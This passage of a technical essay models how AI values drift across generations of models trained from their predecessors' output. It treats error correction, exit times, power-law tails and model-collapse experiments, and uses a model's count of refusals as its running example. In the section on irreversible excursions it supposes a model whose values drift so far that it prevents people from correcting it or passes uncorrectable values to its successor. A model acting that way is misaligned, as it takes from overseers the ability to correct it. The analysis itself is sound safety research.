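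In the refusal example, the last error on this route is 1.9 requests, or 1.7 times the noise. The three before it are 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4 requests, and earlier ones are smaller still. Reaching the limit from the anchor in a single handoff would take an error of 10 requests, or 9.2 times the noise, which is about e^34 times less likely. With weak correction, a large excursion therefore usually results from a run of ordinary errors in the same direction. A team looking for one disastrous training run could examine every handoff and find nothing unusual. This conclusion assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and heavier tails would make a single large jump more likely.

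The factor appears in discrete time as well as continuous time. *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* (2012) proves that as the noise in a chain of discrete steps shrinks, the logarithm of the average wait grows in proportion to L² / 2s².

If no handoff can add an error larger than m, a chain that starts on the anchor always stays within m / (1 − a) of it. With a gain of 0.9 and errors of at most 0.9 requests, no deviation would exceed 9 requests. Bell-curve errors have no maximum, so a chain with such errors eventually exceeds any tolerance. *Martingales and first passage times of AR(1) sequences* (2007) gives conditions under which the chance that a chain has not yet had an excursion falls at least exponentially with the number of steps.

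Bias shortens the wait considerably. If it moves the average deviation to M, somewhere between the anchor and the tolerance, Grebenkov's formula becomes

T ≈ sqrt(2π) × s/(L − M) × exp((L − M)² / 2s²) relaxation times

The multiplier has doubled because nearly all exits now occur on one side, but the exponent depends on the square of the remaining distance, L − M. In the refusal example, a bias of a quarter of a request per handoff produces an offset of 2.5 requests, which shortens the wait from about 930 relaxation times to 75. If the offset is larger than the tolerance, the chain drifts out of the tolerated range. With an offset of 20 requests and a tolerance of 10, this takes about 0.7 relaxation times, or six or seven handoffs.

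### Why the formula is too short for handoffs

At a gain of 0.9, a relaxation time is 9.5 handoffs, so for a tolerance of 4 spreads the formula gives a first excursion after about 8,900 handoffs. This is too early for a chain of handoffs. Only a fraction p = 1/15,800 of generations lies outside the tolerance, and the chance of an excursion within N generations is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the average wait must be at least 1/p, or 15,800 handoffs.

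The formula describes a continuous path and counts every crossing of the limit, however brief. Readings of that path once per handoff follow the handoff equation exactly, but the path can cross the limit and return between two readings. This happens often at a gain of 0.9, because a typical random movement during one handoff is 1.1 requests, while the average excursion goes only about 0.6 requests beyond the limit. Crossings between readings don't correspond to any model, since the chain of models has no values between generations.

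Computer simulations of continuous processes have the same problem in reverse, because they check the position only at intervals and so miss some exits. Gobet and Menozzi (2007), in *Stopped diffusion processes*, proved that moving the limit inwards by 0.5826 × η × sqrt(Δ) corrects for most of the missed exits, where Δ is the time between checks and η is the size of the random push in the continuous equation. Financial engineers had already used such a shift to price options that expire worthless when a share price crosses a barrier.

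To get from the continuous formula to handoffs, the same shift has to go outwards. With a gain of 0.9, η is 0.459 spreads, so the limit moves out by 0.267 spreads. In the refusal example, that means putting 10.67 requests into the continuous formula instead of 10. At this level of accuracy, the leading-order formula is also a little low, by 7% at 4 spreads. Grebenkov's exact integral for a start at the anchor can be expanded into a series that is easy to add up, with z for the tolerance in spreads:

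T = z²/2 + z⁴/12 + z⁶/90 + z⁸/840 + … relaxation times

The general term is z^(2m) divided by 2m × (1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2m − 1)). The next table shows tests of the results for a gain of 0.9.

| Tolerance | One generation outside in | Leading-order formula (handoffs) | Series with shifted limit | Numerical solution (SAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 spreads | 370 | 357 | 849 | 842 |
| 3.5 spreads | 2,149 | 1,554 | 4,163 | 4,106 |
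| 4 spreads | 15,800 | 8,900 | 26,800 | not tabulated |

The shifted series is 1% too high at 3 spreads and 1.4% too high at 3.5, so the true wait at 4 spreads is probably a little over 26,000 handoffs. The uncorrected formula underestimates the wait at 4 spreads by a factor of three. The shift works best when the gain is close to 1. At a gain of 0.75 and 3 spreads, it gives 525 handoffs, compared with 503 from a numerical solution. When each generation corrects errors even more strongly, 1/p is simpler to use because the generations are nearly independent.

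The wait is 26,000 handoffs even though one generation in 15,800 is outside, because excursions come in clusters of about 1.7 on average at this gain and tolerance. Auld and Papastathopoulos describe a result by Ferro and Segers that some gaps between excursions are negligibly short and the rest follow an exponential distribution with a long average. Here about 40% of excursions are soon followed by another in the same cluster. After the remaining 60%, the next one takes about 26,000 handoffs to arrive, so the average over all the gaps is 15,800.

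With the same correction, the average wait for the first excursion falls from about 26,000 handoffs to 950 if the gain rises to 0.95 and the noise stays at 1.09 requests. The wait falls by a factor of about 28, while a single generation becomes 66 times more likely to be outside. The factors differ because each cluster now contains about four excursions. At a gain of 0.99, the average wait is about 130 handoffs.

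At ten generations a year, 26,000 handoffs would take 2,600 years and 950 would take 95 years. These figures are more useful as annual risks, which are about 1 in 2,600 for the first chain and 1 in 95 for the second once the effect of starting on the anchor has worn off. Both risks cover only one dimension of values. With 100 independent dimensions like the one in the refusal example, the first excursion in any of them would come after about 260 handoffs at a gain of 0.9.

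### Can the system come back?

In the cases considered so far, the chain continues after an excursion as it did before. For example, a model that declines 52 borderline requests instead of 40 is a nuisance, but its developers can still train a better successor. The harm depends on how many generations fall outside the tolerance and how long people use them, so the long-run fraction p is the right measure. With a gain of 0.9 and a tolerance of 4 spreads, the expected number outside over 1,000 generations is 0.06, regardless of how they are clustered.

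An excursion could also end the process. A model's values might be far enough from the intended ones that it prevents people from correcting it, or gives its successor values that nobody can later change. The chain would then never return, so the relevant quantity is the chance of getting through N handoffs without a first excursion, exp(−N/T), rather than the long-run fraction of time spent outside. Grebenkov describes the corresponding case in physics, where a particle disappears on reaching the boundary, for instance by reacting chemically there, and calls this chance the survival probability.

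Two processes can rank differently on the two measures. Suppose one developer has a gain of 0.9 and noise of 1.09 requests, and another has a gain of 0.99 and noise of 0.35 requests. Both have a spread of 2.5 requests, so for both, one generation in 15,800 falls outside a tolerance of 10 requests.

| | Gain 0.9, noise 1.09 | Gain 0.99, noise 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Generations outside in the long run | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 15,800 |
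| Excursions per cluster | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Average wait for the first excursion | 26,000 handoffs | 137,000 handoffs |
| Chance of an excursion within 1,000 handoffs | 4% | under 1% |

If a single excursion is irreversible, the second process is about five times safer, because its excursions come in fewer clusters. If excursions are reversible, the two processes do equal harm on average, but the second produces much longer bad periods. A run of eight or nine unacceptable models could be worse than the same number spread over centuries, for example if people stop trusting the developer or adapt to the faulty models.

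Most real excursions probably fall between these extremes. If each outside generation has an independent 1% chance of doing something irreversible, nearly every cluster passes without permanent damage, and the risk again depends on the total number of outside generations. Both processes would take about 1.6 million handoffs on average to reach the irreversible event. Clustering therefore helps only when an excursion is likely to be permanent as soon as it happens.

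The choice between continuous and discrete formulas also depends on when harm can occur. If developers test a finished model before giving it any power, deviations during training don't matter and the discrete wait of about 26,000 handoffs applies. But a system that keeps learning while it works could cross the limit between two scheduled handoffs and do irreversible harm before the next correction, so even brief crossings matter. If its values moved like the continuous process, the average wait at a gain of 0.9 would be about 9,600 handoffs, little more than a third as long.

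All of these waiting times assume a constant gain. If excursions are irreversible because correction fails beyond some distance, correction may weaken before that point. In that case, the first exit would come sooner than any formula here predicts.

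## What if correction varies or weakens far from the target?

Suppose a developer's process halves the inherited deviation in four out of five handoffs. In the rest, the predecessor writes most of the training examples, the successor learns an exaggerated version of the predecessor's habits, and the deviation doubles. If the two kinds of handoff come in random order, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

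With noise of 1.09 requests and a constant gain of 0.8, one generation in 27 million falls outside a tolerance of 10 requests. With the varying gain, which has the same average, and the same noise, about one in 70 does.

### When does a varying gain still settle?

Writing A(t) for a gain that varies at random from one handoff to the next, independently of the errors, gives

x(t+1) = A(t) x(t) + e(t)

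Each handoff multiplies an old deviation by another gain, so one doubling cancels one halving. Five typical handoffs contain four halvings and one doubling, which leave an eighth of the deviation. In general, old deviations fade if the average of log |A| is negative. Here it is 0.8 × ln 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 2 = −0.42, so a stationary distribution exists, provided the noise meets a very mild condition. *Logarithmic Tails of Sums of Products of Positive Random Variables* states this condition as a finite average for the logarithm of large errors, and any noise with a finite variance meets it. *Stability of Perpetuities* (Goldie and Maller, 2000) showed that the sum of all past errors, each multiplied by the later gains, either converges or grows beyond any limit.

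A typical old deviation fades faster here than with a constant gain of 0.8. After ten handoffs, the median surviving share is 1/64, or 1.6%, compared with 10.7% under the constant gain. The average is 10.7% in both cases because a few chains happen to get several doublings.

The variance stays finite only under a stricter condition, that the average of A², written E[A²], is below 1. This is because the variance now follows V(t+1) = E[A²] V(t) + sigma². In the example, E[A²] is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, so the variance grows by sigma² at every handoff, as in a random walk. This growth comes from a shrinking minority of chains that move further and further from the anchor, while most stay close to it. If all chains start at the anchor, their average distance from it never exceeds about four times sigma.

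When E[A²] is below 1, the old formula for the spread still holds with E[A²] in place of a². E[A²] equals the square of the average gain plus the variance of the gain, so a process whose gain varies more has a wider band even if its average gain is the same. The average offset is still b/(1 − E[A]), where E[A] is the average gain, provided the average absolute gain is below 1. In the example, a bias of one request still produces an average offset of 5.

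The next table changes the share of handoffs that double the deviation, while all the others halve it.

| Share that double | Average gain | Long-run spread ÷ noise | Excursions become rarer when the tolerance doubles by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.575 | 1.33 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.63 | 9 |
| 15% | 0.725 | 2.31 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 0.8 | infinite | 4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | infinite | 2.3 |
| 40% | 1.1 | infinite | 1.5 |

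At 40% the average gain is above 1, but a stationary distribution still exists because halvings outnumber doublings. It stops existing at 50%.

Occasional fresh starts can keep the long-run spread finite. *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015) notes that a stationary distribution exists whenever the gain has some chance of being exactly zero. For a developer, a gain of zero would mean training a model entirely from an outside reference, with nothing inherited from its predecessor. If one handoff in ten were of this kind and the rest followed the original example, E[A²] would fall from 1 to 0.9, and the spread would fall from infinite to 3.16 times the noise.

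### Kesten's power law

The last column of the table follows from a theorem of 1973. Kesten, in *Random Difference Equations and Renewal Theory for Products of Random Matrices*, studied the equation above in any number of dimensions. He had met a special case in work on random walks, and he listed other uses, including a model of cultural inheritance by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman. In one dimension, suppose the average of log |A| is negative but some positive number κ satisfies

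E[|A|^κ] = 1

Under some further conditions on the gain and the noise, the chance of a deviation beyond L then falls in proportion to 1/L^κ, a power law with *tail exponent* κ. In the original example κ is 2, so doubling L makes such deviations only four times rarer. With a constant gain and bell-curve noise, doubling L from four standard deviations to eight makes them about fifty billion times rarer.

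The power law appears even when the noise follows a bell curve, and the two-gain example shows why. Ignore new errors for a moment and let u be the chance that a deviation ever reaches twice its present size. It doubles at the next handoff with probability 0.2. Otherwise it halves and then has to double twice, which has a chance of u². So

u = 0.2 + 0.8 u²

and the solution that applies is u = 1/4. Growing fourfold then has a chance of 1/16, and growing eightfold 1/64. Each further doubling costs the same factor of four, and this is a power law with exponent 2. Kesten's one-dimensional proof comes down to the same question of how large a product of gains ever becomes. The noise only has to supply small deviations for the gains to multiply.

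If the gain never exceeds 1 and is sometimes smaller, E[|A|^κ] is below 1 for every κ, so bell-curve noise cannot produce a power law. A process whose gain varies between 0.5 and 0.95 is therefore much safer than one whose gain is usually 0.5 but occasionally exceeds 1.

To find how common excursions are, we also need the constant in front of the power law. Goldie (1991), in *Implicit Renewal Theory and Tails of Solutions of Random Equations*, developed a general method for such tails. His formula for the constant involves the unknown stationary distribution itself, and *Tail estimates for stochastic fixed point equations via nonlinear renewal theory* calls it unsuitable for numerical purposes. But when κ is exactly 2 and the noise averages zero, the unknown part cancels. What remains is

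P(|x| > L) ≈ sigma² / (2 E[A² ln |A|] L²) = 1.2 (sigma/L)²

For noise of 1.09 requests and a tolerance of 10, this is 1.4%, the one in 70 at the start of this section.

Kesten's theorem doesn't quite cover the example, because it excludes gains whose logarithms all lie on a *lattice*, an evenly spaced set of values. The logarithms here are ln 2 and −ln 2. Kevei (2016) covers such gains in *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case*. For them, L² times the chance of an excursion approaches a pattern that repeats each time L doubles, and this pattern need not be constant. Excursions still become four times rarer with each doubling, but the decline in between may be uneven.

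Kevei illustrates the uneven pace with the St. Petersburg game, in which a player wins 2^k ducats if a coin first lands heads on toss k. The chance of winning more than a given sum stays constant between powers of two and halves at each power. Bell-curve noise smooths out such steps almost completely, and in the two-gain example the pattern stays within about 2% of an exact power law.

Kevei's proof also suggests how large excursions arise. It multiplies the probability of each gain A by A^κ, which turns the 80% of halvings into 20% and the 20% of doublings into 80%. On the way to a large excursion, about four handoffs in five are therefore doublings. The deviation grows by about half per handoff on average, so it takes only five or six handoffs to go from the size of the noise to ten times that. This can happen within the first ten generations, whereas a constant gain of 0.99 takes much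 longer to approach its long-run limit. The new errors along the way may be ordinary, so a team has to watch whether existing deviations are growing.

A run of bad handoffs becomes more likely if their causes persist. *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* credits Brandt with extending the condition for a stationary distribution to gains that are correlated over time, and de Saporta with extending the power law to gains that follow a Markov chain. Suppose doublings still make up 20% of handoffs, but each has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The average of log |A| is unchanged, so deviations still settle into a stationary distribution. But doubling the tolerance now makes excursions beyond it only 1.75 times rarer, instead of four times, and even the average size of a deviation is infinite. Replacing a faulty component quickly helps a developer much more here than in a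 process with a constant gain.

The variance cannot be infinite on a test of 100 requests, because a model meant to decline 40 can decline at most 60 too many. The power law can hold only up to distances where such limits begin to matter.

### One badly botched handoff

Large excursions can also come from the noise. With a constant gain of 0.8 again, the errors could instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a bell curve near the middle, but the chance of an error beyond L falls only as 1/L³. Its variance is finite, so the formula for the spread still holds, and noise of 1.09 requests gives the same long-run spread as before, 1.8 requests. But excursions beyond 10 requests now affect about one generation in 800.

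Nearly all of them begin with a single bad handoff. An error of more than 10 requests has a chance of about 1 in 1,800. Two consecutive errors of more than 5 requests each have a chance of less than 1 in 50,000, and the handoff between them would shrink the first. With bell-curve noise, by contrast, a run of moderate errors was a more likely cause than a single large one.

An error made j handoffs ago can still cause an excursion if it was larger than L / a^j. If α is the exponent of the noise, adding up these possibilities gives, for large L,

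P(|x| > L) ≈ P(|e| > L) × (1 + a^α + a^(2α) + …) = P(|e| > L) / (1 − a^α)

For a gain of 0.8 and α = 3, the multiplier is 2.05, so after one botched handoff an average of about two successive models fall outside the tolerance, however wide it is. At a gain of 0.9, the average is 3.7. With bell-curve noise, by contrast, excursions eventually become isolated as the tolerance widens.

Grey's *Regular Variation in the Tail Behaviour of Solutions of Random Difference Equations* (1994) proved that noise with a power-law tail gives the stationary distribution a similar tail, and that a converse also holds. The result allows nonnegative random gains that meet some conditions. Konstantinides and Mikosch's *Large Deviations and Ruin Probabilities for Solutions to Stochastic Recurrence Equations* studies the case where the average of A^α is below 1. The gains alone would then produce a thinner tail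 than the noise does, so the noise determines how common large excursions are.

This is the easier problem for developers to detect. If they compared every new model with the anchor, they would find an error of 10 requests at the handoff that caused it and could discard the model before it trained a successor.

### A correction of fixed size

So far, each correction has removed the same fraction of the deviation, whatever its size. But a developer may only have enough staff to fix a certain number of faults per generation, however many the model has. If each handoff reduces the deviation by 0.46 requests, that is 23% of a deviation of 2 requests but less than 5% of a deviation of 10.

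The continuous version of the model makes such cases easy to compare. If f(x) is the pull towards the anchor at a distance x, the stationary density is proportional to

exp(−2 F(x) / η²)

where η is again the size of the random pushes and F(x) is the area under the curve of f between the anchor and x. The shape of the pull then determines the tail.

| Pull at distance x | Density far from the anchor |
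|---|---|
| α x (proportional) | exp(−α x² / η²), a bell curve |
| c (constant) | exp(−2 c x / η²), an exponential |
| c / x (weakening) | x^(−2c/η²), a power law |
| None beyond some distance | Flat, so no stationary distribution |

For separate handoffs with a constant pull and bell-curve noise, the exponential falls at the same rate, with sigma in place of η.

A constant pull of 0.46 requests with η at 1.09 gives a spread of 1.8 requests, the same as the proportional pull with a gain of 0.8. The next table compares how often generations go beyond 10 and 20 requests in the cases discussed so far.

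| Process | Beyond 10 requests | Beyond 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.8, bell-curve noise | 1 in 27 million | under 1 in 10^27 |
| Constant pull (continuous version) | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 5 million |
| Gain 0.8, Student's t noise | 1 in 800 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Gains of 0.5 and 2, bell-curve noise | 1 in 70 | 1 in 280 |

The first three have the same spread and noise, so a developer who knew only those two figures could misjudge the risk by a factor of more than 30,000.

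A constant pull also has no relaxation time. A deviation of 10 requests takes about 22 handoffs to disappear, and a deviation of 20 takes twice as long, whereas a proportional correction would take the same number of handoffs to halve either one.

Bias is a more serious problem because a constant pull, unlike a proportional one, does not grow with distance to balance it. A bias larger than c therefore pushes the values away without limit. Even a smaller bias does much more damage than it would under a proportional pull. If each handoff adds a quarter of a request of excess caution, the constant pull in the table leaves one generation in 44 more than 10 requests too cautious, compared with about one in 1.4 million under a proportional pull with a gain of 0.8.

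The chain can still have a stationary distribution if the pull weakens with distance, as long as it doesn't weaken too fast. If the pull at distance x is c/x, a stationary distribution exists only if c is more than half of η². For η = 1.09, the pull at a distance of 10 requests must therefore exceed about 0.06 requests per handoff. If the pull weakens faster than 1/x, there is no stationary distribution.

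### A correction that gives out

Correction might stop altogether at some distance from the target, for example because a model no longer identifies its deviation as a fault. A later section covers whether AI systems have such a limit. If they do, their values follow a random walk beyond it. If the scale is unlimited and the walk has no bias, the values would eventually return to the limit, but the average wait would be infinite. There would be no stationary distribution, because the values would spend an ever larger share of the time far from the target.

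For a long time, though, the chain may look as if it had settled. Biological populations can behave the same way. *Quasi-stationary distributions for structured birth and death processes with mutations* (2009) explains that competition for limited resources can make extinction certain, even though the population fluctuates for a very long time first. A *quasi-stationary distribution* describes this period. It stays the same from one step to the next when we count only the populations that still survive. If a population starts from this distribution, its time to extinction is exponentially distributed.

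If the region where correction works is several spreads wide and the gain inside it is constant, the chains of models that have never left it have a quasi-stationary distribution that is almost the same bell curve as before. The formulas for the spread and the offset therefore still describe a chain well until it escapes, but not over the infinite future, where the risk of escape at each handoff matters instead.

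That risk depends on the strength of the pull at every distance between the anchor and the edge. In the continuous version of the earlier example, with a gain of 0.9, a spread of 2.5 requests and an edge at 10, the average wait before the first exit was about 9,600 handoffs. If the pull grows as before up to 5 requests but then weakens steadily to zero at 10, the area F under the pull curve halves. The exponent in the exit-time formula then drops from 8 to 4, and the average wait falls to about 830 handoffs.

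About 95% of generations lie within 5 requests of the anchor, where the two processes are identical. Developers could watch either process for dozens of generations, estimate its gain and spread correctly, and still not know which of the two waiting times applied.

A chain that leaves the region where correction works may still return. With no pull and no bias outside that region, a chain that is 1 request past the edge has about a 5% chance of getting 20 requests past it before coming back. A scale with ends also limits how far the chain can move. If the pull in the example grew normally up to 10 requests from the target and then stopped, about one generation in 230 would be beyond that distance on the refusal test, which runs from 0 to 100 refusals. If the pull continued, the figure would be one in 15,800. Values with many dimensions leave far more room for a chain to move away without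 returning than a count of refusals does.

Bias makes a chain that has left the correction region much less likely to return. Inside the region, a bias of a quarter of a request per handoff moves the average by only 2.5 requests, but outside it no correction opposes the bias. A chain that has gone 10 requests past the edge in the direction of the bias has only about a 1.5% chance of ever returning.

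## What happens in experiments that train models on model output?

Suppose a model has to learn only the mean of a population. The true mean is 0, and single observations have a variance of 1. The first model generates 1,000 observations around its own estimate, and each later model averages its predecessor's observations to get a new estimate, then generates 1,000 more around it. An average of 1,000 observations typically differs from the mean used to generate them by 1/sqrt(1,000), or 0.032. Each handoff adds a new error of this size to the previous estimate, so the estimates follow a random walk. If the first estimate is 0, the standard deviation of later estimates is 0.1 after ten handoffs and 0.22 after fifty.

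Now let 100 of the 1,000 observations at each handoff come fresh from the real population. They centre on the true mean whatever the predecessor's estimate was, so only the other 90% carry its deviation forward. With w for the share of fresh data,

x(t+1) = (1 − w) x(t) + e(t)

The gain is 1 − w, where w is the correction strength, so here it is 0.9. If the variance stays fixed at 1, the noise is still 0.032, because each model averages 1,000 observations. The spread therefore levels off at 0.032 / sqrt(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.07.

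The same arithmetic applies to the refusal example if a successor learns how often to refuse only by imitating 1,000 of its predecessor's decisions. A yes-or-no decision with a 40% chance of refusal has a standard deviation of 0.49. After ten handoffs, the spread would be about 5 requests in 100 and still growing. If a tenth of the decisions came instead from people who judged as the developers intend, the spread would never exceed about 3.6 in 100.

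### Model collapse

In 2023 and 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that generative models trained only on their predecessors' output gradually lost information about the real data, a failure that researchers call *model collapse*. Other groups trained models on mixtures of real and synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original real data along with all the synthetic data produced since, and the error stayed bounded. Bertrand and colleagues combined the original data with only the newest synthetic data and found that training was stable if the synthetic share was small. Alemohammad and colleagues collected new real data for every generation and found that a modest amount of synthetic data helped, but too much did harm.

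*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) reviews these approaches and analyses the last one mathematically. The table gives results for the mean under all four. Every chain begins with an estimate from 100 real observations.

| Data for each new model | Gain | Long-run spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic observations from the latest model | 1 | no limit |
| The original 100 real ones and all synthetic ones so far (900 per generation) | 1, but the noise shrinks | 0.108 |
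| The original 100 real ones and the latest 900 synthetic ones | 0.9, towards the original sample's average | 0.121 |
| 100 fresh real ones and the latest 900 synthetic ones | 0.9, towards the true mean | 0.073 |

An estimate from the original 100 observations alone has a spread of 0.1, so in the second and third rows the synthetic data makes the estimate slightly worse. As He and colleagues point out, all the synthetic data derives from one batch of real data and can't contain more information than that batch, so only fresh data improves on the first estimate.

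The chain in the second row avoids collapse without correcting any errors. Each new batch is a smaller part of a growing total, so each new error counts for less and the variances add up to a finite sum. The chain in the third row does correct errors, but it is pulled towards the average of the original sample, which is itself typically off by 0.1. So the absence of collapse in an experiment is not enough to show that the gain is below 1 or that the chain is moving towards the correct value.

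### How much weight for the real data?

A developer who can tell real from synthetic data need not weight every observation equally. If each generation has n fresh observations and m synthetic ones, and gives the fresh ones a total weight of w, the long-run variance is

V = [w²/n + (1 − w)²/m] / (1 − (1 − w)²)

He and colleagues proved this for data with a bell-curve distribution. It is the stationary formula again, with the noise variance in the numerator. The best constant weight is

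w = (sqrt(R² + 4R) − R) / 2, where R = n/m

With 100 fresh and 900 synthetic observations, the best weight on the fresh data is 0.28, which cuts the spread from 0.073 under pooling to 0.053. The best correction strength was also 0.28 when the measurement error was three times the training error. The two problems are the same, since an average of 100 fresh observations is three times as noisy as an average of 900 synthetic ones. When the two batches are equally large, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Pooling the data always gives the fresh observations too little weight.

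The same weight is best for a broad class of regression models and for estimating whole distributions, at least when samples are large. The tests used simulated data and one real tabular dataset, so they give no direct evidence about language models.

### Why variety disappears

The calculation has held the variance at 1, but a generative model also has to learn how varied its data should be. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses a chain in which the mean is known and each step re-estimates the variance from n synthetic observations. Each estimate is the previous variance times a random factor that averages 1, so this is a chain with a varying gain. As in the earlier example of halvings and doublings, the variance shrinks towards zero in a typical chain but grows very large in a few. The squared factor averages 1 + 2/n, so the average squared error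 grows without limit.

Of 10,000 simulated chains with a true variance of 1 and n = 100, about 10% had a variance below 0.05 after 100 generations, and more than 70% did after 500. The largest variance after 500 generations exceeded 10,000, but someone who ran a single chain for that long would most likely see its variance fall close to zero.

Giving fresh data a surprisingly small weight keeps the error from growing without limit. A weight of w multiplies each random factor by 1 − w, and the error stays finite, though possibly large, as long as the average square of the reduced factors is below 1. This condition gives the same threshold as He and colleagues, w > 1 − sqrt((m − 1)/(m + 1)), which is about 0.1% for m = 900 synthetic observations.

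Developers could also leave the gain at 1 and make each handoff more precise than the last. Xu and colleagues treat recursive training as a random walk of the model's parameters, where a larger sample means a shorter step. If generation t produces 1,000 × t² observations for its successor, the variances of the steps have a finite sum, but the fiftieth generation has to produce 2.5 million observations. For unbiased estimates of a mean, it is enough for the sample size to grow faster than t to the power 1 + s, for some s above zero. If the estimator is also biased in the same direction every time, by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, even t² growth fails, because the biases shrink only as 1/t and their sum has no limit. The error in the first estimate remains however fast the samples grow.

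### What a chain of image models converges to

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The last steps are numerically unstable, so in practice the process stops a little early and leaves some noise in the output. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines where a chain of such models ends up if a share w of each training set is fresh data.

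They break the data's distribution down into components, from coarse features such as the average to fine ones such as separate clusters. Suppose the leftover noise preserves a share c of some component. The next model then has c times a mixture of the true component, with weight w, and the predecessor's version, with weight 1 − w. The gain is c (1 − w), and the chain settles at a fraction

w c / (1 − (1 − w) c)

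of the true component. With 10% fresh data, a feature that loses 1% per generation ends up 9% too weak, and one that loses 10% per generation ends up 53% too weak. With half of the data fresh, the second loss falls to 18%. This is the offset formula b/(1 − a) at work. The finer feature has the lower gain, 0.81 instead of 0.89, yet it ends much further from the truth because its bias is ten times as large.

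Khelifa and colleagues proved that, without other errors, the chain converges to a single limiting distribution at a geometric rate. For any w below 1 and any fixed stopping point, that limit differs from the real distribution unless the real data already looks like pure noise. Stopping later in each successive generation removes the difference in the long run. If the other training and sampling errors are bounded by the same amount in every generation, the chain stays within a fixed distance of the limit.

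The measurements covered eight generations of models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with fresh data making up 10% to 90% of the training data. The models contracted toward the predicted limit, and did so faster with more fresh data. The most visible fault was a loss of fine detail, which was fastest when the share of fresh data was small. The leftover noise can't explain this loss, because it adds fine-grained variation to images. The researchers attribute the loss to the learned models' own errors. The theory limits the size of these errors but doesn't predict them.

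### When a judge chooses what the next model learns

Unlike these loops, one that a researcher ran in 2026 involved values. It used two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned them so that they tended either to choose risky gambles or to write insecure code. The gambling score was the share of answers that picked the risky option. For insecure code, the model answered three questions about its coding habits, and a copy frozen before the fine-tuning rated the answers from 0 to 1.

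In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred. The model trained on those, and the value was then measured again on a separate set of prompts. The runs differed in the judge and in the sources of the candidates and alternatives.

The simplest forecast was that the value would move to the average of the answers the judge had kept. Over 340 rounds, it missed by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The experiment also tested a forecast that doesn't require waiting for the judge's choices:

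change in value ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the candidate answers, and agreement is the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. The product needs almost no scaling factor because the best two of six draws from a bell curve average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1. Breeders use a similar equation to predict how much a herd or crop will change under selection.

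Most of the change in a run's values came in the early rounds. Forecasts based only on first-round measurements missed a run's final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for forecasts that assumed no change. The average error of the first-round forecasts rose from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, while that of the no-change forecasts rose from 0.31 to 0.43.

The researcher then added random errors to the forecast at three points: the measurement of the value, the judge's choices and the training. The final values of the simulated runs had a standard deviation of 0.387, close to the observed 0.370. The runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20) and moved slightly more in total. The bands meant to hold 80% of final values held 89%, so they were a little too wide.

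This matches the handoff model in having a predictable pull, some noise and a spread that the two together explain. But it is weaker support than it first appears, because the pull was towards whatever the judge preferred, and the equation does not include the developers' intended value. If the judge is indifferent, agreement is zero and the equation predicts no change, which means a gain of 1. If the judge favours risk, the value rises wherever it starts.

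The value eventually stops rising because the candidates become alike. Suppose every prompt has the same chance p of a risky answer, so that the spread is sqrt(p (1 − p)). If p starts at 0.5 and agreement stays at 0.4, the equation raises p to 0.70, then 0.88, then the top of the scale. There, nearly all six candidates are risky, and even a judge with the opposite preference has few safer answers to choose from. In one run that had become stuck this way, adding answers from the original model restored the variety, and the judge could then move the value again. Another run had climbed nearly to the top, and replacing its judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the climb. Each intervention was tried in only one run.

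The final spread of 0.370 is also not the stationary spread s. The runs used different judges and sources of answers, so much of the scatter probably reflects those differences rather than accumulated noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and evenly scattered values would have one of 0.29, so the runs must have finished mostly towards the two ends.

One set of runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, yet some went up and others went down. The judge's agreement depended on the answers it compared, and training kept changing those answers, so small early differences grew. Near the point where runs split, the loop behaves like a chain with a gain above 1, which is the opposite of contraction, although each branch may later settle.

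### Two judges in one loop

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a training loop in which two parties select outputs. The Owner, representing the developer, chooses which outputs the next model learns from. The Public then shares or upvotes some of that model's outputs, which join the pool of training data. Both follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which an output's chance of being selected from a group is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward.

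If the Owner and the Public have the same favourite outputs, the models converge on those outputs exponentially fast and all others disappear. If they share only some favourites, only the shared ones remain. If they share none, the models keep only those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best. When there is any disagreement between the two, no loop of this kind can simultaneously preserve both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point.

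This is again contraction towards the selectors' preferences. Selection preserves the proportions among outputs that a selector likes equally well, so deviations in those proportions have a gain of 1. The theorems assume that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly and that preferences never change. With real training noise, the proportions among equally liked outputs would drift.

The Owner's priority in the third case is less certain than the other results. In large groups, each selection multiplies an output's frequency by a factor proportional to e to the power of its reward. If both selections acted fully on every generation, the loop would favour the outputs with the highest combined reward, regardless of who chose first.

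The experiments don't resolve this. In one, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to write sentences of the length preferred by two selectors, the Owner and the Public. When both wanted four words, the average reached four within ten rounds. When the Public wanted five or six words and the Owner wanted fewer, the average settled at around four. The paper gives the Owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second is consistent with the theorem.

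### Rewarding only the answer

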